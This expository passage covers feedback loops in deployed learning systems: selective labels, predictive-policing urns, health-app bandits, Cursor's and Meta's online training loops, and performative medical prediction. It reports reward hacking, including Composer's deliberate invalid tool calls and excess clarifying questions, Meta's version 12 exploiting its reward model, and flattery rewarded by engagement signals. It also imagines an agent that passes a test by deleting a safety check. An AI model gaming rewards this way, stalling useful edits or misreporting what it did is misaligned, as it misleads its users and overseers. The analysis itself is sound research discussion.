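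Courts provide one useful source of variation. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts that the 2017 bail study relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges and on differences in how lenient the judges were. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 70. An analyst can take the 90, use the model to remove the 20 it rates as riskiest, and count missed court dates among the remaining 70. Those outcomes are all on record, so the analyst can compare them with the outcomes of the 70 whom the stricter judge released. But the test can't cover a model that would release any of the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

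Some defendants are legally ineligible for bail, so their probability of release is zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using expert agreement to fill in some of the missing labels. If many judges consistently refuse to release a certain kind of defendant, the analyst uses their shared decision as the label. This is reasonable if the judges are right, but if they share a prejudice, the system will be trained on that prejudice as if it were fact.

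### An urn that sends out patrols

A system that retrains on its own selective data can make the selection more extreme with every round. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed this for software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Their simplest model has one officer, two regions and an urn of coloured balls, red for region A and black for region B. Each day goes as follows:

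1. The department draws a ball, sends the officer to the region of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.
3. If the officer finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.

The mix of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime happens. Suppose the regions have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Early luck determines where the patrols go, and later data never correct the imbalance.

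The result is worse when the crime rates differ slightly. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of black balls tends to 100%. At first the officer visits both regions equally often and finds a few more crimes in B. The extra black balls lead to more visits to B, where the officer then finds more crimes and adds more black balls. The number of new balls for each region is proportional to its crime rate multiplied by its number of visits, so a region gains balls partly because it was visited more. A recommender that learns only from clicks on items it showed can similarly narrow the range of items it shows.

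Ensign and colleagues' correction adds one step. After the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other region's colour. Let *s* be the share of red balls and λ_A and λ_B the two crime rates. The chances of adding a ball on a given day are then

- *s* × λ_A × (1 − *s*) for region A;
- (1 − *s*) × λ_B × *s* for region B.

Both contain the factor *s*(1 − *s*), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the crime rates alone. Suppose patrols go to A on 900 days out of 1,000 and to B on 100, and both regions have a 10% crime rate. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps a tenth of the crimes from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each. Ensign and colleagues point out that the rule is a variant of a 1952 method for surveys with unequal sampling probabilities. Inverse propensity weighting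 comes from the same method, but it changes how much each record counts, whereas the urn rule discards records.

They then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, that had 609 and 379 past incidents. Estimates of drug use suggested that the busier area should get 56.7% of the patrols. Without the correction, that area ended up with all the patrols. With it, the area's share seemed to settle near that figure. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officer goes, reduced the error but didn't remove it. The correction also helped in simulations with the model behind PredPol, a commercial product, although the predictions stayed noisy.

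The simulations assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. If people in one district call the police less often, the corrected system will still underestimate crime there, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail. The correction also needs some randomness in where officers go, because an area that never gets a patrol produces no discovered crimes to reweight. The simulation chose a region at random each day, in proportion to predicted crime, but they describe PredPol as sending officers to the areas with the highest predictions.

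### What exploration costs

The direct remedy for missing labels is *exploration*, sometimes choosing an action other than the one that looks best to learn how people respond. A simple version picks an action at random a fixed share of the time. Thompson sampling is more selective. It chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far, so it explores less as evidence accumulates.

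When a system explores, it gives up the extra reward that the better action would have earned. If programmers accept suggestion A 30% of the time and suggestion B only 20%, showing B on 100 occasions loses about ten acceptances. That loss is minor for a coding assistant, but a lender who approves applicants at random may lose the money it lends, and few people would accept a court that released defendants in order to collect data.

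Mobile-health apps lie in between, because a badly timed prompt does little harm but too many may lead people to ignore them all. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a first study of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short bouts of physical activity. For 42 days, 37 inactive adults could receive a suggestion at five times a day, and each time the app sent one with a probability of 0.30, whatever the circumstances. The suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study.

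The second version, for people with mildly raised blood pressure, used Thompson sampling and updated its estimates every night. It kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8, so even when the algorithm was almost certain that a suggestion would help, it sent nothing one time in five. Liao and colleagues set these limits so that the algorithm would keep learning as people changed and later researchers could evaluate other policies from the log. With these limits, no record needs a weight above 10 in such an evaluation. *reBandit* (2024), an algorithm for reducing cannabis use, has limits of 0.2 and 0.8 so that researchers can evaluate other policies from its log.

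HeartSteps also kept a running "dosage" for each person. At every decision time, it multiplied the old dosage by 0.95 and added 1 if the person had received a suggestion since the previous decision time. The algorithm used the dosage to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce future activity, and compared this loss with the immediate benefit. When sensors indicated that someone might be driving, HeartSteps sent nothing, so the log contains no evidence about suggestions to drivers, and collecting it would be unsafe.

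### Prompts to brush

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, used a similar method with an electric toothbrush that recorded each session. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on its use by 79 patients of Los Angeles clinics between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm calculated a probability of sending each person a prompt before their usual brushing time, then used that probability to decide at random whether to send it. It updated its estimates every Sunday with everyone's data. If a fault kept it from making its normal schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5, so propensities were known even on those days.

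An algorithm that maximised only the next brushing session would probably send too many prompts. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore subtracted a cost for tiring people. The reward began with brushing quality, which was the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. If the app sent a prompt, two penalties could apply:

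- one if the person's recent brushing quality averaged more than 111 seconds and they had received prompts on more than about half of recent occasions;
- another if they had received prompts on more than about 80% of recent occasions, however well they brushed.

Prompting on 60% of occasions would thus trigger a penalty for a good brusher but not for a poor one. Specialists chose these thresholds, and Trella and colleagues tuned the size of the penalties in simulations. The earlier brushing studies behind the simulations had sent no prompts, so they contained no direct evidence of how people tire of prompts.

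To test whether the algorithm had learned anything real, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in a given situation, then compared the results with the actual trial. The algorithm had learned that prompts helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts did not help in the morning when someone was already brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A third pattern, for poor brushers in the morning, was probably due to chance, though it would have looked like successful learning without the simulations.

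*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that everyone in the trial used Oralytics. The randomised prompts can provide evidence about the effect of a prompt, but the trial had no comparison group without the app. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of a trial registration, lists a controlled trial with 230 people, due to run from January 2026 to September 2027.

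### Does the learning pay?

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) compared learned nudges with random ones in a much larger trial. The trial randomly assigned 13,463 users of Fitbit, Google's activity tracker, to four groups. One group received no nudges from the study. The other three received one a day, chosen at random for one group, by a fixed rule based on a survey for another, and by a contextual bandit for the last. The bandit had 12 actions, each combining one of six themes with one of two times of day, and it retrained every week on propensity-weighted data. It also explored by choosing some nudges uniformly at random. The paper describes this setting inconsistently, so the random share was either 20–30% or 70–80%.

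In the first month, the bandit group's daily steps rose by 296 more than those of the group without nudges, and by 218 more than those of the random group. The second figure is a rough estimate of the daily steps lost by exploring all the time. In the second month the advantages fell to 210 and 147 steps, and the difference from the random group was no longer statistically significant. The 135-step advantage over the fixed rule wasn't significant either. None of the trial's four main comparisons was significant, and the analysis left out 43% of the people enrolled. The trial provides some evidence that the bandit learned something useful early on, but it doesn't establish a lasting advantage over random choice.

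Another option is to collect exploratory data before the algorithm starts learning. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a HeartSteps trial for cardiac patients in which, twice a day, the app sends an activity suggestion with a constant probability of 0.5. The researchers use the data to set the starting estimates for an algorithm in a forthcoming trial, so the algorithm should need to explore less with its first patients.

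Each of these designs can explore only the choices its designers allow. Oralytics randomised whether to send a prompt, but it timed every prompt by the brushing habits people had described before the trial. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), a later analysis of the data, warns that such times can drift from people's actual routines, and finds brushing in only 56.4% of the time windows. The toothbrush recorded sessions with or without a prompt, so the researchers could test which scheduling rules would have matched real brushing times better. But the log has no labels showing whether prompts sent on those schedules would have led anyone to brush more.

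## Updating a deployed model from user responses

An operator with a log of labelled responses still has to decide how to change the model's weights and how often to release the result. In periodic retraining, which most chatbot developers have used, the operator gathers responses for weeks or months, then trains, tests and releases a new version. In continuous online updating, the operator releases a slightly changed model every few hours and trains the next one on the responses it receives. *Position* (2026) argues for continual updates on the grounds that a deployed system never behaves perfectly, so an operator who largely ignores its feedback keeps giving up performance. The argument assumes that a higher reward means a better system, which was not always true at Cursor or Meta, two companies that have published accounts of their own loops.

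### From accepted suggestions to new weights

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026). One of the editor's models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, in which each action earns a numerical reward and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely.

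Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach the model when to stay silent. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

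which is positive only when *p* is above 0.25. The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated, and also takes account of the suggestion's size.

The training program then applies a *policy gradient*. For each suggestion, it works out which small change in the weights would make that suggestion more likely. It moves the weights that way if the reward was positive and the opposite way if it was negative, by an amount proportional to the reward. With *x* for the context, *a* for the action and π for the policy, as before, the average change is

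the mean of *r* × ∇log π(*a*|*x*),

where ∇log π(*a*|*x*) is the direction in weight space that raises the log probability of the action fastest.

This average is correct only for *on-policy data*, meaning data produced by the version of the model being trained. After one update, the logged suggestions are from the previous version. Cursor therefore releases the updated model and collects new responses before the next step, a process that takes one and a half to two hours.

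The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers got about as much useful help with fewer interruptions, although acceptance doesn't show whether they kept the code.

### What fresh data gains and costs

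An operator could in principle keep using an old log by correcting it with propensity weights, but this works badly for long texts. Suppose a new version gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a 500-token answer a probability 1% higher than the old version did. The whole answer is then about 145 times as likely, so it gets a weight of about 145, and a few such answers can dominate the update.

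Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* gives direct evidence for training on fresh data. It describes a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained two copies of one model, the first on conversations with the latest version and the second on conversations with earlier versions. In both cases the model being trained wrote new replies, so only the conversations leading up to them differed. Meta then randomly assigned users to one copy or the other in an A/B test. Fresh conversations raised "engagement depth" (the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all) by 10.6% and "engagement breadth" (the average share of periods in which each user was active) by 1.6%.

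Reward models also go out of date. Meta trained one on comparisons collected up to September 2024. It agreed with annotators on 73% of that month's batch but only 57% of October's, where guessing would give 50%. Adding October's comparisons to the training data raised agreement on October's batch to 72%.

Frequent updates have drawbacks, however. The data from a single cycle are noisy, so each update needs a great many responses, and a service with few users may have to wait longer to collect them. Labels must also arrive before the next update. A programmer usually reacts to an edit within an hour, but a bug in released software may take weeks to appear. A five-hour cycle is also too short for the seven-day A/B tests that Meta runs before adopting a version.

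Training on fresh conversations can also perpetuate a model's bad habits. Meta removed all emojis from the text its reward model scored, so the reward model could no longer reward them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes the increase to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations, and now cleans those turns before training.

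### Reward models and selected outputs

A reward model can score outputs that no user has reacted to. Meta trains its main one on pairs of replies, where an annotator has marked the better of the two. The model gives each reply a score *s*, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the annotators' choices.

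The operator can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, or to select examples. The second method, rejection sampling, works as follows at Meta:

1. Take a recent conversation and pick a suitable model to continue it.
2. Have that model write several replies.
3. Score them all and keep the best one, provided its score passes a threshold.
4. Train the chatbot to reproduce the replies that remain.

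The last step, *supervised fine-tuning*, raises the probability of every reply in the dataset, so it depends heavily on how well the replies were selected. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on unselected answers from real chatbot conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test that compares answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Some of the answers came from older, weaker chatbots, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

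Training only on selected good outputs also discards what the model could learn from bad ones. *Direct preference optimisation* instead trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that training on pairs in this way beat fine-tuning on the better answers alone in all their comparisons.

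### Learning from what users write next

All these methods reduce a user's reaction to a score or a choice between two answers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that this loses a lot of information, since a correct but repetitive answer and a short one full of typing errors could both get 0.8. Their method trains a model to write an answer given the request and the comment that the answer received. After training, the operator asks for an answer that would earn a comment such as "correct, efficient and compact". Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, place this method at one end of a scale, because it keeps the whole comment, and training on preferences at the other.

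Jin and colleagues used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again with a clarification, correction or other guidance, while only 1.25% expressed praise. To learn from the guidance, they had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, so that it would give the better answer the first time. The training data also included a summary of each user's preferences, based on their past conversations.

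Another model, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's originals 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after. When the rewriting model saw neither the original answer nor the user's comment, the figure after training was 46.3%, so the comments accounted for less than a third of the gain.

Filtering with a reward model mattered more. The filter removed rewrites that scored below the original answers, along with other low-quality examples. The improvement on real users' requests was 23.4 percentage points with the filter and only 2.5 without it. Some filtering makes sense because users write confused and contradictory things, but it means that the reward model's scores heavily influence what the chatbot learns. Another weakness is that the users in the training conversations were reacting to ChatGPT's answers, not to those of an earlier version of the trained model.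 Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones reconstructed by a smaller model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do without both the rewrite and the reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The training program calculates the probability of each token in the reply twice, once from the original request and once with the complaint added. The signal for each token is

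log(probability with the complaint / probability without it).

If the complaint cuts the probability of "water" from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is about −2.3, and the update makes the word less likely in that position. The signal for "YES" may stay near zero. The method therefore penalizes individual words in an answer, which a thumbs-down can't do. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

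Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback raised its AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its score on an instruction-following test from 83.9 to 85.0. With randomly chosen conversations the gains were about half as large, and the score on hard mathematics and coding requests fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. A smaller model gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1), but its score on the hard requests also fell. The training was off-policy because the answers came from other chatbots, and it lacked the usual correction because those chatbots' probabilities were not available.

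The method can also adapt a model quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed, the model soon adapted to the new taste. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

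Cursor trains its coding model Composer 2.5 with a similar method, but the extra text is a hint, such as a list of available tools, placed where the model went wrong. One error among hundreds of steps would barely affect the final reward, while the hint changes the probabilities only at the step where the error occurred.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. A programmer describes a task, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers. *UserRL* (2025) reports some success with language models playing the users, and the training carried over to real people in some evaluations. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated users inevitably introduce errors, and described how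 Cursor also trains Composer on real users.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, uses them to update the weights, and tests the new version to check that it has not become worse at something. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The process takes about five hours, so programmers may use several versions in one day.

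In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are useful improvements for a product with many users, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they show that the loop can improve what it measures but are weaker evidence that the code improved in ways users' reactions miss.

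### Two ways to avoid a penalty

*Reward hacking* means raising the training score in ways the designers did not want, and Cursor found two cases in Composer. The first involved tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a real attempt would usually receive a negative reward, while an invalid call received none. Each update made the failed attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, other outputs became more likely, including invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer as making invalid calls deliberately, though this mechanism doesn't require intent. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

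The second case was harder to notice. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Programmers do want a question when their request is ambiguous, but they want an edit when it is clear. Tab's simplified reward favours a suggestion over silence once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. Composer's reward had a quirk, which Jackson and colleagues do not specify, that kept it from ever shifting back to favour editing. Composer asked more and more questions, and its rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

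Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. Neither reward measured whether the question was worth asking.

### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that it also makes hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

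That last condition assumes away most of the problem, because reward hacking happens when the reward does not capture what users want. Users are well placed to expose faults that get in their way, such as repeated needless questions. But Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with discovering that fault, and programmers' annoyance had not been enough to make the reward discourage the questions.

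The argument fails for faults users can't see. Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a failing test in a payment system, and it does so by removing the check for expired cards. The test passes, and the programmer keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so the edit counts as a success by both of Cursor's published measures of user satisfaction. If customers' payments start to fail three weeks later, about a hundred five-hour cycles may have passed, and the reward for that edit will long since have been used to update the weights. Similarly, the airline customers in Kongsilp's simulation thanked an agent for cancellations it had not made.

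Simulated training has an advantage in catching faults that users wouldn't notice, because its designers can plant a fault and check for it. Cursor's tests before each release may also catch some hidden faults, if they cover the right ones. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, since the programmer will judge a finished result. But a programmer who returns after several hours to a large block of new code may read less of it closely.

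### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's loop is much slower and gives users' reactions a smaller role. Meta built 15 versions of its character chatbot, starting from its Llama 3.1 model. It tested the first seven mostly inside the company before the public launch in July 2024, and released the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven of those eight raised engagement in A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

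For each version of the model, Meta samples recent conversations and takes at most 3% from any one character, so that a few popular characters don't dominate. Trained annotators compare alternative replies, and a reward model trained on their choices supplies the main reward. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta relies mainly on annotators because users' signals stay noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas Meta can control which replies annotators compare and how they judge them.

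Meta also trained models to predict five user signals, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. These two largely agreed with the annotators' preferences about which versions were better. Even so, Meta decided against using any of them as a direct reward because of four biases:

- **Delayed feedback.** The predictor undervalues clarifying questions, as described earlier.
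- **Ending bias.** Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The predictor therefore rewards flattery, a problem Meta compares with the one OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images. The predictor can score well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
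- **Confounding context.** A user who was already happy may react well to a mediocre reply, so the predictor relies too much on the mood of earlier messages.

A predictor with either bias can still test well at forecasting reactions, because pleasantries and a happy user do make a thumbs-up more likely. The biases become a problem when a chatbot trains on the forecasts, because it can then produce more pleasantries at any point in a conversation, where they don't indicate a good reply.

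Meta therefore uses the thumbs-up and continuation predictors only as additional scores when it ranks replies for rejection sampling. This limits the damage because the predictors can only affect which of the existing models' replies is selected. A flattering reply that appears once in a million attempts will almost never be among eight candidates, but reinforcement learning could make it common if it scored highly. Selection can still favour the more flattering of eight ordinary replies, and this effect could build up over many versions.

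### How version 12 failed

Reward models trained on annotators' choices also have errors, and version 12 of Meta's model exploited them. Before release, Meta has a reward model choose between the new version's reply and the old version's reply to the same message. The new version's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons it wins. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65%. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from public users but only 43.7% on those from internal testing. When Meta released it in an A/B test, engagement breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

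Meta concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. Scores on public conversations kept rising after real quality had stopped improving, while the low win rate on internal conversations was a warning sign. Version 12 also used many more emojis, which Meta reduced by changing its annotation guidelines and training data. But emoji use had already spiked in version 11, when depth rose by 18.2%, so it probably doesn't explain the failure alone.

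Afterwards, Meta set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate and an ideal target of 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between public and internal conversations as a warning sign. Versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, and engagement rose again. The ceiling is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is thin because it consists of one clear failure and three later successes that also had other changes. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the limit as 70%. A fixed ceiling would also miss a version that scored 58% by exploiting the reward model's errors.

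A reward model could predict engagement perfectly without measuring whether the chatbot was good for its users. Depth counts only people who used the chatbot, so it can rise when users leave. If 50 people each send 20 messages and another 50 each send 2, the average is 11. If half of the second group stops using the chatbot, the average rises to 14. Breadth would show that loss, but neither measure distinguishes an enjoyable conversation from one that a lonely person finds hard to stop, or from one that is long because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the user.

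Other measurements gave mixed results. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But version 7 scored lower than the Llama model it came from on a test of difficult mathematics (50.5% compared with 68.0%) and on a programming test (66.6% compared with 86.0%). Meta accepted these losses because people came to the chatbot for company and entertainment, and its A/B tests used breadth and depth as the main measures of success.

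## When the intervention alters the label

A hospital alert is meant to prevent the event it predicts. If doctors act on the alert and the patient stays well, the hospital records a good outcome for a high-risk patient, and that outcome becomes a label for the next version of the model. The label is correct, but it describes a patient who received extra care because of the alert. An operator who treats it as evidence of what happens without the alert will underestimate the danger.

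*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls this *outcome performativity*: the outcome depends on the prediction as well as on the facts of the case. It is a special case of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that in this special case the labels change but the features don't. An intervention can also alter a label without affecting the outcome, if the person who supplies the label has already seen the system's answer.

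### Scores that never settle

Suppose patients with a certain set of test results have a 40% risk of an emergency if nobody treats them. The hospital's first model, trained on old records, gives them a score of 40%. The software sends an alert for any score above 20%, and the treatment that follows cuts their risk to 10%. A year later the hospital retrains the model on that year's records. In those records 10% of these patients had an emergency, so their new score is 10%. The alerts for these patients stop, doctors no longer give them the treatment, and their risk returns to 40%.

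| Year | Score in use | Alert | Patients who have an emergency | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10% | 10% |

Each model describes the previous year accurately but is badly wrong about the year in which doctors use it. Larger samples wouldn't help, because the example has no sampling error. Monthly retraining would only make the scores alternate monthly. If the hospital pooled every year's records, the score would drift towards the 20% threshold and the alerts would switch on and off around it, even though the patients' risk is always either 40% or 10%.

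The outcome is different if doctors treat patients a little more intensively for every rise in the score. Suppose that

new score = 0.4 − 0.5 × old score.

The scores start at 0.40, then run 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.275 and so on, settling near 0.27, where retraining no longer changes them. The model also passes an ordinary accuracy test, since about 27% of these patients do have an emergency. But the untreated risk is still 0.40, so a doctor who reads the score as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk. Patients also do worse than under the first model, because its score of 0.40 led to enough treatment to bring their risk down to 0.20, while the settled score leaves it at 0.27.

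Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this process in general. They write the score after each round of retraining as

ρₑ = *h*(ρₑ₋₁),

where ρₑ₋₁ is the score that doctors acted on and *h* gives the risk that results. They assume that a higher score leads to more treatment and that more treatment lowers the risk, so *h* slopes downwards. There is then exactly one score, *z*₀, that equals the risk it produces. Their Theorem 1 shows that the steepness of *h* determines what happens next:

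- If the slope at *z*₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle unless they start at *z*₀. They end up alternating between two values.
- If treatment changes gently enough with the score, and risk changes gently enough with the patient's condition, the scores converge.

The second example has a slope of −0.5, so it converges. The first example falls outside the theorem, which assumes that treatment varies smoothly with the score. With a sharp threshold, the risk drops from 40% to 10% as the score passes 20%, so no score equals the risk it produces.

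Scores can also alternate when treatment varies smoothly with the score. In one of Liley and colleagues' examples, the untreated risk is 50% and treatment changes the patient's condition only slightly, but the risk is very sensitive to that condition. By their formula, the scores go from 50% to 4% to 43%, and eventually alternate between about 33% and 9%.

Retraining can also make a better method look worse. In a simulation, Liley and colleagues replaced a crude score, which only divided patients into two groups, with a standard statistical model. Without any interventions, the average error fell from 0.124 to 0.056. When doctors had acted on the crude score before the new model was trained, the new model's error was 0.197, and a hospital that compared this with the crude score's 0.124 might reject the better method.

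### Prevention and self-fulfilling prediction

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. Anyone who then compares predictions with outcomes will find fewer cases than the model predicted and may conclude that it overestimates the risk. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital could withdraw a model that was helping patients.

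When a poor prognosis leads to less treatment, the error is reversed, and the retrained model can underestimate a patient's chance of survival. Balcarcel and colleagues' second example, hypothetical like the first, concerns ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and often causes complications, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015–20 predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO from them, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on records from 2020–25, their predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, but the records can't show this because the hospital never tried it on them.

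Coma care has the same problem without any retraining. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, imagines a patient whose brain tests predict a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct even if the patient would have recovered with continued care. Mertens distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when the patient would have died anyway. Afterwards it's hard to tell which kind it was, so mistakes never appear in the record.

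A model's score on a standard accuracy test can improve even when using the model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating every patient but wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are expected to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

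Invented numbers show the effect on the test. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. After the change, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second do. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. Although 20 more patients die within six months, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the groups' survival rates now differ more.

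Successful prevention has the opposite effect. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. A new model leads doctors to treat the high-risk group, and only 20 of those patients then have heart attacks. The AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, even though the model helped prevent 20 heart attacks.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a rise or fall in AUC indicates harm. Their result applies when the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

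| Whom doctors treat under the model | Treatment before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good prospects | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Few hospitals will meet these strict conditions exactly, but the table shows that a higher AUC after deployment is not always good news.

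They also examine *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients with a score of 30% have the event. If a model is calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated after doctors start using it, then in their setting the outcomes in each group can't have changed. Either doctors gave treatment to the same patients as before, or the changes in treatment had no effect. The model may still be useful for telling patients what to expect, but it has not improved treatment.

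### Evidence from hospitals

The largest test of these effects is a simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. They used 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to model what would have happened if clinicians had acted on predictions of death or acute kidney injury. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the interventions worked.

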